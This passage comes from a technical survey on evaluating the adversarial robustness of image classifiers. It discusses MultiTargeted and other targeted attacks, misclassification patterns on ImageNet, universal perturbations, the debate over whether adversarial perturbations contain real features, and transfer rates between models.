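- z_dog − z_cat = −0.6 − 0.8δ

Raising the input increases the logit of "lynx" relative to that of "cat", but at δ = 1 it is still 0.1 lower. Lowering the input does the same for "dog", which overtakes "cat" at δ = −0.75. An attack on the logit margin increases the gap between "cat" and whichever wrong class currently has the higher logit. From a positive δ, that class is "lynx", so the attack ends at δ = 1 with the prediction unchanged. From a negative δ, it is "dog", and the attack finds the error. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

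An attack that increases only the gap for "dog" moves to δ = −1 from any starting point, so two runs, one aimed at each wrong class, always find the error.

More steps would not help the untargeted attack, because it is already at the edge of the allowed range. More random starts help, but sometimes slowly. In a more extreme example from Gowal and colleagues, two random starts find the error 25% of the time, so each start has about a 13% chance of finding it. Even ten starts would miss it about a quarter of the time.

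Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with one input to measure how often an untargeted attack misses an error. With three classes and two starts, the attack found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, because climbing in either direction led to an error, but it succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one was within reach. With more than three classes, the attack also did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach. A well-defended classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so these missed errors matter most for the models that look most robust.

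### The MultiTargeted attack

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, is a version of PGD that changes its loss from run to run:

1. List the wrong classes to try, either all of them or the T classes with the highest logits on the original image.
2. Take a class t from the list and start from a random point within the budget.
3. Take K gradient steps that increase z_t − z_y, the target's logit minus the true class's, and project back into the allowed region after each one.
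4. Count the image as an error as soon as the classifier outputs any class other than y.
5. If that does not happen, try again from new random points, up to a set number of starts, and then move on to the next class.

The attack aims at particular classes, but its goal is untargeted, so a run aimed at "truck" that ends in "dog" still succeeds. The loss also depends only on classes t and y, whereas Carlini and Wagner's loss for a chosen class applies a penalty until t has the highest logit.

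The order of two maximisations explains why this works:

max_δ max_{t≠y} (z_t − z_y) = max_{t≠y} max_δ (z_t − z_y)

The left side is the largest logit margin that any allowed perturbation can produce, and an error exists if it is positive. The right side maximizes the gap for each wrong class separately and then takes the largest result. The two sides are equal for every classifier, but the right side can be easier to compute. In a linear classifier, each gap has the same slope everywhere, so gradient steps reach its maximum from any starting point if the allowed region is convex, as it is for the L∞ and L2 budgets. One run per wrong class is then enough to find an error if one exists.

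That guarantee does not extend to deep networks. Gowal and colleagues drew two-dimensional examples with non-convex regions. In these examples, the ordinary margin loss was more likely than MultiTargeted to find the worst perturbation, but a slight shift of the input reversed the advantage. They expected MultiTargeted to do well on networks that are close to linear within the perturbation budget, as earlier research had found adversarially trained networks to be.

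The cost is the number of steps times the number of starts per class times the number of classes. With 200 steps, 20 starts and all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, that is 36,000 gradient steps per image. For a fair comparison, Gowal and colleagues gave untargeted PGD the same total. They also tuned its optimiser, step size and loss, while MultiTargeted kept fixed settings. These are the robust accuracies after runs of 1,000 steps:

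| Classifier | L∞ budget | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted found errors on about 50 more of the 10,000 test images. Extra starts hardly helped untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if most starting points lead it in the wrong direction.

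On MNIST the untargeted attack did slightly better. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network's gradients, which vary much more from point to point around an image than those of the CIFAR-10 networks. The search then needs many starts for each loss, but MultiTargeted has to divide its starts among nine losses, one for each wrong class. MultiTargeted worked better on a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear, which supports this explanation, though they compared only a handful of networks.

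### A gap of almost five points

The difference can be much larger. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained a 106-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 unlabelled images from the web. It classified 86.46% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 63.65% under 20-step FGSM, 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted.

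The last two attacks both used 200 steps per run, but untargeted PGD had 20 starts in all and MultiTargeted had 20 per class. The extra starts alone probably do not explain the gap. Uesato and colleagues also tried untargeted PGD with 1,000 starts of 100 steps. This took nearly three times as many gradient steps as MultiTargeted, but it was slightly weaker than untargeted PGD with 20 starts of 200 steps.

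The usual check for gradient masking did not reveal the problem either. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, left 64.9% of images correctly classified, so it found fewer errors than PGD. An evaluator who stopped there would have had some reason to trust PGD's figure of 61.10%, although PGD had missed errors on at least 480 of the 10,000 images.

Uesato and colleagues plotted the loss around four images on which only MultiTargeted had succeeded. The surfaces were fairly smooth, but as in the one-number example, the slope over a large part of the allowed region led PGD towards one edge while the error lay near another. On some other images that PGD missed, the final loss varied between restarts, which Uesato and colleagues regard as evidence of masking, so misdirection may not be the only reason PGD misses errors.

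The choice of attack also changed which training method looked best. These networks share one architecture, with 34 layers:

| Training | Multi-step FGSM | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.93% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| With 100,000 unlabelled images | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| With 200,000 unlabelled images | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| With 500,000 unlabelled images | 58.04% | 48.99% |

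The network with 200,000 extra images beat TRADES by 5.07 points under FGSM but by only 0.77 under MultiTargeted. The network with 500,000 extra images went from about one point above TRADES to 3.6 points below. The two attacks also differ in their loss and in the number of steps and starts, so only part of these changes comes from aiming at each class.

### Nine targets out of 999

AutoAttack's targeted attacks, APGD-T and FAB-T, aim in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeting also reduces FAB's computation when there are many classes, because each step needs the gradient of only one logit difference.

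Nine targets cover all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of those in ImageNet. Trying all 999 would increase each targeted part from 900 iterations per image to 99,900. It is sensible to target only the wrong classes with the highest logits, and even a few targets can help. On all three ImageNet networks that Gowal and colleagues tested at 16/255, MultiTargeted with only two target classes found more errors than untargeted PGD with the same computation.

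But a class outside the shortlist can have a closer boundary, as it did for the two ImageNet photographs that withstood AutoAttack. AutoAttack can reach such a class only through its two untargeted parts or by accident while aiming at another class, which is another reason its ImageNet accuracy figures may be too high. Testing only the shortlisted classes doesn't show how many errors are missed.

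A recent test on 530 classes gives some idea of what nine targets can add. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on networks that identify people from photographs. Some of the networks had defences meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing the training photographs, which is a different threat from adversarial perturbations. These are the robust accuracies on 1,024 images:

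| Network | L∞ budget | APGD-CE (untargeted) | APGD-T (nine targets) | Square Attack | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, no defence | 0.0025 | 15.0% | 12.3% | 89.4% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-18, no defence | 0.0025 | 23.1% | 19.4% | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152, NegLS defence | 0.031 | 78.2% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, MID defence | 0.0025 | 12.7% | 44.0% | 90.5% | 9.3% |

On the undefended networks, APGD-T found errors on about 3 to 4 percentage points more of the images than APGD-CE did, although it targeted fewer than 2% of the wrong classes. APGD-T also had nine runs, while APGD-CE had one.

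On the NegLS network, the targeted attack found far more errors than the untargeted one. The untargeted goal was not the obstacle, since Square Attack is also untargeted and found almost all the errors. The cross-entropy loss is a more likely cause, because its gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. On the network with the MID defence, the untargeted attack found many more errors than the targeted one. Robust accuracy under the two attacks combined is lower than under either alone, so each found errors that the other missed. Replacing untargeted attacks with targeted ones would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by more than 30 points.

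### Getting one search to try more classes

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a way to try more classes with less computation. They first attacked 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks with untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and recorded the wrong class predicted in each error. The errors fell mostly into a few classes, with cars usually misclassified as trucks and planes as ships. In their average counts, the two most common wrong classes for each true class account for 58% of all errors, compared with 22% if errors were spread evenly.

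Errors can concentrate in a few classes even when an attack misses nothing. If the nearest error for most cars is "truck", even a perfect attack would produce many "truck" errors. Checking whether a search that explores more classes succeeds on more images is a better test of whether the attack missed any.

Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter to encourage this:

L = ‖softmax(αz / ‖z‖∞) + noise − Y‖₂

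Here Y is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, so the attack pushes the network's output away from the correct answer. Dividing the logits by the largest of their absolute values removes their scale, as the denominator of DLR does. With α = 10, which Schwinn and colleagues used throughout, logits of 9, 7, 5 and −2 become 10, 7.8, 5.6 and −2.2. At every step, the Gaussian noise changes how strongly the loss rewards each wrong class, so the search does not keep following the same one. Adding noise to the outputs would not have this effect with cross-entropy, which depends only on the output for the true class. Once the attack has found an error, it divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, which favours smaller perturbations and does not affect the success rate.

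With 100 iterations, Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 networks, compared with cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR. The gain over the best of those three was 13.8 points on one network but at most one point on 16 of the others.

Schwinn and colleagues report the effect of each component only for the network with the large gain. Cross-entropy left that network's accuracy at 52.34%. Rescaling the logits lowered it to 18.29%, switching to the distance from Y lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy therefore came from rescaling, though noise contributed nearly a quarter.

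On another network, which had an unusually large gap between losses, the noise led the attack to a wider range of wrong classes. Schwinn and colleagues also followed the straight line from each image to its final perturbed version. The average margin became positive 63% of the way along for Jitter and 42% for cross-entropy. They take this as a sign that Jitter finds directions that look unpromising at first. But Jitter also shrinks its perturbations once they succeed, which leaves the perturbed images closer to the boundary. That alone would make the crossing come later along the line.

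Schwinn and colleagues did not compare Jitter with an attack on each class in turn. One of their networks, trained with extra unlabelled images, also appears in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| APGD with this loss | Iterations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DLR, one start | 100 | 60.88% |
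| Jitter, one start | 100 | 60.08% |
| DLR, five starts | 1,000 | 60.62% |
| Jitter, five starts | 1,000 | 59.90% |
| Targeted DLR, one start for each of nine classes | 900 | 59.54% |

Ten times as many iterations improved the untargeted DLR attack by only 0.26 points, while dividing a similar number of iterations among nine target classes improved it by 1.34 points. Trying every class was a stronger test than Jitter on this network, but a single Jitter run achieved more than half of that gain with a ninth of the computation. Jitter is therefore useful for quick tests and perhaps for datasets with many classes, though all 19 networks were for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

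### Why a low success rate for random targets proves little

All the attacks above aim at particular classes, but any error counts as a success. Another kind of test picks one random wrong class for each image and counts only the images that the classifier assigns to that class, so a low rate does not mean that errors are rare.

Suppose that a classifier has C classes and that perturbations within the budget can push image i into mᵢ of the C − 1 wrong ones. For N correctly classified images and a perfect search, the two rates are

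- random-target success rate: r = (1/N) Σ mᵢ/(C − 1)
- share of images with any error: e = the share with mᵢ ≥ 1

The error rate e is therefore at least the random-target success rate r and at most (C − 1)r, where C is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 the error rate can be up to nine times the random-target rate, and on ImageNet up to 999 times. If every ImageNet photograph could be perturbed into just five of the 999 wrong classes, an attacker aiming at a random wrong class would succeed 0.5% of the time, while an untargeted attacker would succeed on every image.

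The choice of attack can change how two networks compare. Gowal and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained against random targets at 16/255, the usual practice on ImageNet at the time. Two came from Xie and colleagues, who had found that adding blocks to "denoise" a ResNet-152's internal features made it more robust to random targets. The denoising network also looked more robust than the other under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

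Gowal and colleagues suggest that small perturbations can reach fewer wrong classes in the denoising network. That would lower its random-target rate and make untargeted PGD more likely to miss the errors that remain, as it did with the random linear classifiers. Both tests could then make the denoising network look more robust even though an error exists for just as many images as for the other network. Gowal and colleagues note that their result does not contradict Xie and colleagues' finding, which concerned only random targets.

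Targeted tests may still be useful on ImageNet, whose classes include more than a hundred dog breeds. Like Kurakin and colleagues, an evaluator might reasonably want a measure that excludes confusions between breeds.

Choosing a random target leaves out most confusions between similar classes, but it also misses most serious errors. Suppose a small perturbation can make a classifier label a photograph of a husky as any of five wrong classes, two of them other dogs and three of them vehicles. An attacker who wants a serious mistake can choose any of the three vehicles and will always succeed, yet a test that picks one target at random from the 999 wrong classes will record a serious error only 3 times in 999. Clean accuracy also counts a confused breed as a mistake, so comparing it with a targeted rate mixes two definitions of error.

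An evaluator who cares only about serious errors can group related classes and count an error only when the prediction falls outside the correct class's group. With little change, MultiTargeted could aim at each class outside that group in turn and stop only when the classifier outputs one of them. The result would depend on how the evaluator grouped the classes, but it would measure how often a serious error is possible, which aiming at a random class does not.

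## Which wrong class results, and does the perturbation contain evidence for it?

The errors that Schwinn and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 fell mostly into a few classes, and the same happens on ImageNet. Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, ran 16 untargeted gradient-based attacks on four ordinary ImageNet networks, using 1,000 photographs that all four classified correctly. They then looked up where each resulting class had ranked for the unaltered photograph:

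| Rank of the resulting class on the unaltered photograph | Share of the 64,000 attacks |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 52.2% |
| 3rd | 12.2% |
| 4th | 5.8% |
| 5th | 3.4% |
| 6th to 1,000th | 21.6% |
| No change (the attack failed) | 4.7% |

Of the attacks that succeeded, about 77% produced one of just four classes, out of 999 possible wrong ones.

For one photograph of a pair of jeans, 63 of the 64 combinations of attack and network produced "miniskirt" and the other produced "hoopskirt". Most photographs gave more varied results. The 16 attacks often produced the same class for a photograph on any one network, but the same attack often produced different classes on different networks. Jung and colleagues conclude that the network influences the resulting class more than the attack does. All the attacks were gradient-based, which makes matching classes more likely, yet some pairs of attacks still often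 produced different classes. Two versions of one attack produced the same class for 973 of the 1,000 photographs on MobileNet, while two dissimilar attacks on VGG-16 did so for only 274.

### Similar classes and serious errors

Many of the likely wrong classes are also close in meaning to the right one. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, used seven networks and 19,025 photographs that all seven classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed perturbations on one network, aimed at a chosen class, and tested them on the others. They counted 289,244 cases in which the second network's answer was neither the true class nor the chosen one.

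In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong answer was among the five highest-ranked classes for the unaltered photograph, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. The true class always holds first place, so the lists contain only four and two wrong classes. (The paper also gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 74.6%.)

Ozbulak and colleagues also checked whether the wrong class belonged to the same group as the true one in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings on which ImageNet is based. The "by chance" column below shows the share one would expect if all 999 wrong classes were equally likely:

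| Group of the true class | Classes in the group | Wrong class in the same group | By chance | Wrong class in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% | 72.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

The last two rows show that a class can rank high for a photograph without being similar in meaning. When a mechanism was misclassified, the wrong class was mostly in the top five but almost never in the same group, perhaps because objects that WordNet groups by meaning need not look alike.

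Ozbulak and colleagues regard a large share of these errors as plausible misclassifications and want evaluators to take the hierarchy into account. Their design is unusual in that every perturbation had missed its target on the second network, and the L∞ budget for PGD was 38/255, more than nine times the usual 4/255. But Jung and colleagues found a similar concentration with untargeted attacks run directly on each network, using a budget of 8/255 for the L∞ versions, so the pattern does not depend on either of these features.

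An error rate that counts all errors alike therefore mixes confusions between similar classes with more serious mistakes. If an evaluator accepted any canine class for a photograph of a dog, 84.6% of the canine errors would no longer count as errors. The remaining 15.4% does not measure how often a serious error is possible, because Ozbulak and colleagues did not specifically target classes outside the canine group.

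### One perturbation for many images

So far the attacker has computed a new perturbation for every photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single δ that changes a network's answer on most images. With f(x) for the predicted class and r for the desired rate, δ has to stay within the budget and satisfy

Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] ≥ r

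where the probability is over natural images. Their algorithm builds δ up from a set of training images:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Add δ to the next image. If the network's answer has already changed, move on.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across a boundary, and add that change to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget.
5. Keep going through the set until the share of changed answers reaches r.

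For each of six networks, a single perturbation computed from 10,000 training images, with an L∞ budget of 10 levels out of 255, changed the predictions on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions. Later methods do better. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 97.3% on VGG-16 at the same budget, compared with 78.3% in the original study. All these rates count changed predictions rather than errors.

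The attack is untargeted, yet most images end up in a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the class that GoogLeNet assigned to most of its images after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most pointed to a single class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting images.

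The perturbation's own content may also influence which wrong class results. Weng and colleagues describe a later study of universal perturbations, which found that most perturbed images usually received the same label. The average logits for these images also resembled the logits for the perturbation alone, so the network seems to classify the perturbation more than the photograph. Ordinary untargeted perturbations, by contrast, usually produce a class that already ranked high for that photograph.

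### Evidence that people do not see

A perturbation contains evidence for a class if the pattern it adds also helps to identify real images of that class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is often the case. They define a feature as any function h that computes a number from an image. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1:

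- h is useful if E[y · h(x)] > 0, so that it correlates with the true class
- h is robustly useful if E[min_δ y · h(x + δ)] > 0, so that the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since both help lower the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues study a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. A small example of that model shows how an error can rest on real evidence. Suppose an image consists of just two numbers, one for the outline of the object and one for a faint texture:

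| | Mean for class +1 | Mean for class −1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Texture | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The best classifier weights each number by its mean for class +1 divided by its variance. The score is therefore outline + 40 × texture, and a positive score means class +1. The outline alone would give the right answer 84.1% of the time, the texture alone 97.7%, and the two together 98.7%.

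Changing the two numbers in proportion to their weights lowers the score fastest. An L2 perturbation of length 0.2 in that direction changes the outline by only 0.005 and the texture by almost 0.2. A typical image of class +1 moves from (1, 0.1) to about (1, −0.1), and its score falls from 5 to −3. Its outline is still typical of class +1, but its texture is now typical of class −1.

Among unaltered images with these two values, class −1 is about e⁶, or 400, times as common as class +1, so the classifier's answer would almost certainly be right if nobody had altered the image. A person who notices only the outline would call it a mistake.

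### Training on relabelled images

Real photographs don't come with a list of features, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. If perturbations contain useful features of the class they aim at, a new network should be able to learn that class from them. The experiment has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t.
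3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier output t. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5.
4. Label the perturbed image t, although a person still sees the original class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

They chose t in two ways. In one version it was random, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels were right by accident. In the other it followed a fixed rule, under which all images of one class received the same new class. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. These are the accuracies on unaltered test images:

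| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore learn to recognise most ordinary photographs from a training set that looks almost entirely mislabelled.

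With random labels, another possible explanation is that the perturbation might make the visible content very slightly more like class t, and a network could add up these slight changes over thousands of images. Ilyas and colleagues call this leakage of robust features. They cite Goh, who measured it and found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy.

The fixed rule excludes this explanation, as the two-number example shows. Suppose the attacker moves every image by 0.2 towards its new label, and under the fixed rule the new label is always the opposite class. The average product of each number with the label is then:

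| | With the true label, before the attack | With a random new label | With the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 0.005 | −0.995 |
| Texture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With random labels, the 0.005 is leakage in the correct direction. Under the fixed rule, it is far too small to offset the outline's original link to the other class, so a network that learned from the outline would misclassify most unaltered images. The best linear classifier for these relabelled images weights the outline by −0.995 and the texture by 40. Its 91% accuracy on unaltered images is due only to the texture.

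The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10. A network that had learned only the visible content under the fixed rule would give the wrong class for almost every test image, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from the perturbations. This figure probably understates how much evidence the perturbations contain, because the visible content leads the network towards wrong answers.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They started from unrelated photographs and altered each one until its internal features in an adversarially trained network matched those of a chosen training image. A new network trained normally on the altered photographs had good accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack. Vulnerability therefore depends on what the training images contain as well as on the training method.

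### Perturbations without useful features

In this example, the experiment would fail if the first classifier had, by an accident of training, put a large weight on a third number unrelated to the class. An attacker would change that number, and the new network would learn to rely on it, which would not help it classify unaltered images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations of this kind for a real network. He trained one CIFAR-10 network f to attack and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. At each step his attack reduces

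L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L(f, x, t) is the loss of f when the label is t. The first term pushes the attacked network towards t, and the second keeps the other ten on the true class y. At 8/255, the attack reached its target on 98.6% of images, but the same perturbations hardly ever worked on a newly trained network.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list. The last column below gives the share of unaltered test images that the new network assigned to the next class, which is the answer it would give if it had learned from the visible content:

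| Perturbation | Norm and budget | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | L∞, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD | L2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | L2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both kinds of perturbation almost always made the attacked network predict the chosen class, but a new network could learn to recognise that class only from the ordinary perturbations. A successful attack therefore does not prove that the perturbation contains evidence for the chosen class.

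Nakkiran's result shows that his perturbations contain no usable evidence for the target class on balance, but it does not quite show that they are free of features. The second term in his loss rewards any change that makes the ten other networks more confident in the true class. The perturbations may therefore contain extra features of the true class. The new network would learn to associate these with the next class's label, which would also push its accuracy towards zero.

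Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data have no vulnerable direction. The images are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier would withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. These errors come from fitting the wrong labels, and the changes that cause them contain no evidence for the wrong class.

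In their reply, published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and their paper had already cited his construction as an exception. Their main claim is that correcting flaws in classifiers will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as some perturbations exploit features that actually predict the class. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim, and he also concludes that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others do not.

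Researchers disagree about how much evidence for the target class ordinary PGD perturbations contain. Nakkiran suggests that PGD follows a gradient with two parts, one related to real features of the target class and one random, so the perturbations pick up some of those features. Ilyas and colleagues object that if the perturbations contained only a little of them, the new network would rely mainly on visible content, whereas their networks learned more from the perturbations. Nakkiran's L2 results also favor the perturbations, by 33.2% to 27.3%, but his L∞ results favor visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The answer therefore depends on the norm and perhaps on how the networks were trained.

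Another comment in the same discussion, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised the possibility that the new network copies the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that it cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, and that copying features is what they claim happens. Nakkiran's images support their reply. The old network gave the new label to almost all of these images too, but the new network did not learn from them, so agreement with the old network is not enough.

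The definition of a non-robust feature supports the theory less well than the experiment does. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust partner that agrees with it on all real images and differs only on altered ones. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows some such artificial combinations, but argue that a network trained on them would not have done well on unaltered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful, and points out that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from supervised models, which learn from labelled images. Their experiment shows that the features help another supervised model, but not whether they would help one trained differently.

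### What a network learns from universal perturbations

Magnified universal perturbations often look like the class they aim at, so they might contain more evidence for that class than ordinary perturbations do. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds with the relabelling experiment. All the perturbations aimed at a chosen class. Most tests used ImageNet-M10, which has ten broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "truck".

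A universal perturbation does not work on every image, so Park and colleagues kept only the images on which it did and reduced the other training set to match. With random new labels, the new networks had these accuracies on unaltered images:

| Images | Norm and budget | Trained on ordinary perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10 | L2, 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
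| ImageNet-M10 | L∞, 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

When a fixed rule set the new labels, networks trained on the universal L∞ perturbations still reached up to 19.1% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, so leakage cannot explain everything they learned. The gain is small, though. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 with its features frozen at their random starting values exceeds 30%.

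The more images a perturbation had to work on, the less a new network could learn from it. At an L2 budget of 6, accuracy was 74.5% when each perturbation had to work on one image, 57.1% for two, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Sharing the budget among images does not explain this drop, because accuracy was still 76.6% when the budget for a single image was halved.

A lack of variety might explain part of the gap. If thousands of images labelled "bird" contain nearly the same faint pattern, a new network can fit them by recognising that pattern, without learning what else birds have in common. Park and colleagues used more distinct universal perturbations and found only a marginal improvement. But their perturbations for a given class tended to look alike even when the search started from different points, so this test does not rule out the explanation.

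Universal and ordinary perturbations also differ in where their effect comes from. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of universal perturbations and tested each alone. The most effective patches also looked most like the target class. One, for example, had the outline of a bird's head. They found no recognisable regions like these in ordinary perturbations.

Universal perturbations also tolerate shifts better than ordinary ones. When Park and colleagues moved perturbations by more than eight pixels relative to the photograph, ordinary ones fell to the level of chance, while universal ones kept part of their effect. This is roughly what one would expect, because shifting the perturbation to the right has the same effect as shifting the photograph to the left, and a universal perturbation should also work on the shifted photograph. But Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust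 Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that standard universal perturbations often stop working after combinations of changes such as rotation, scaling and altered contrast.

Universal perturbations thus contain patterns that people recognise but give a new network only a weak signal. Park and colleagues found that magnifying the patterns made them more effective on ordinary networks, but an adversarially trained network still did not respond to them. A faint bird's head is evidence of a bird in the everyday sense, but ordinary perturbations are so informative to a new network mostly because of something people cannot see.

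### Adding evidence and removing it

All these relabelling experiments used perturbations aimed at a chosen class. An untargeted attack can succeed without adding any evidence for the class it produces. The earlier photograph had logits of 9 for "cat", 7 for "lynx" and 5 for "dog". If a perturbation lowers the "cat" logit to 6 and leaves the others unchanged, the classifier outputs "lynx". The perturbation has removed evidence for "cat", and any evidence for "lynx" was already in the photograph. The high share of errors that fall on the second-ranked class is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with attacks that slightly raise that class's logit.

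The strength of the evidence also depends on when the attack stops. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class barely leads. Ilyas and colleagues instead made the target class as likely as possible within the perturbation budget, so their perturbations probably contain more evidence for that class than the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

Many perturbations that aim at a class by ordinary gradient steps can therefore fairly be said to contain evidence for that class, if evidence means a pattern that helps to predict the class in real images. Nakkiran's perturbations are an exception, and the claim remains unproven for untargeted ones. With adversarially trained classifiers, the evidence is sometimes visible. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier for some of the altered images.

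One could test whether untargeted perturbations contain evidence for the wrong class by labeling each altered image with the class the attack produced and training a new network on these images. The test would need a control, because the resulting class depends on the photograph. The cats that become "lynx" may be the ones that already looked most like a lynx, and a network could learn from that resemblance alone. Training a second network on the unaltered photographs with the same new labels would measure this effect, and any accuracy the first network gained over the second would come from the perturbations.

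## How often do errors and chosen classes carry over to other models?

Nakkiran's perturbations made one network output a chosen class on almost every image, but they hardly ever worked on another network. Ordinary perturbations transfer better, especially if the attacker only wants an error. Black-box attacks that use a substitute model (the surrogate) depend on transfer to the model under attack (the victim). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer between a few per cent and almost 100%, depending on factors such as the two models and the dataset.

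### Two transfer rates

Let g be the victim, y the true class of an image, and x′ an altered version computed on the surrogate. If the attacker aimed at class t, an evaluator can calculate two rates from the same altered images:

- error transfer rate: the share with g(x′) ≠ y
- target transfer rate: the share with g(x′) = t

The second can never exceed the first, because t is a wrong class. Suppose the victim's logits for the horse photograph are 10 for "horse", 8 for "deer", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "truck". A perturbation makes the surrogate output the chosen class, "truck", but has a weaker effect on the victim, lowering "horse" by 3 and raising "truck" by 2. The victim's logits are now 7, 8, 7 and 6, so the error transfers, but the victim outputs "deer" instead of the chosen class.

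The transfer rates also have different denominators. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts only altered images that already succeeded on the surrogate, while *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* also includes those that failed on it.

### One surrogate or several

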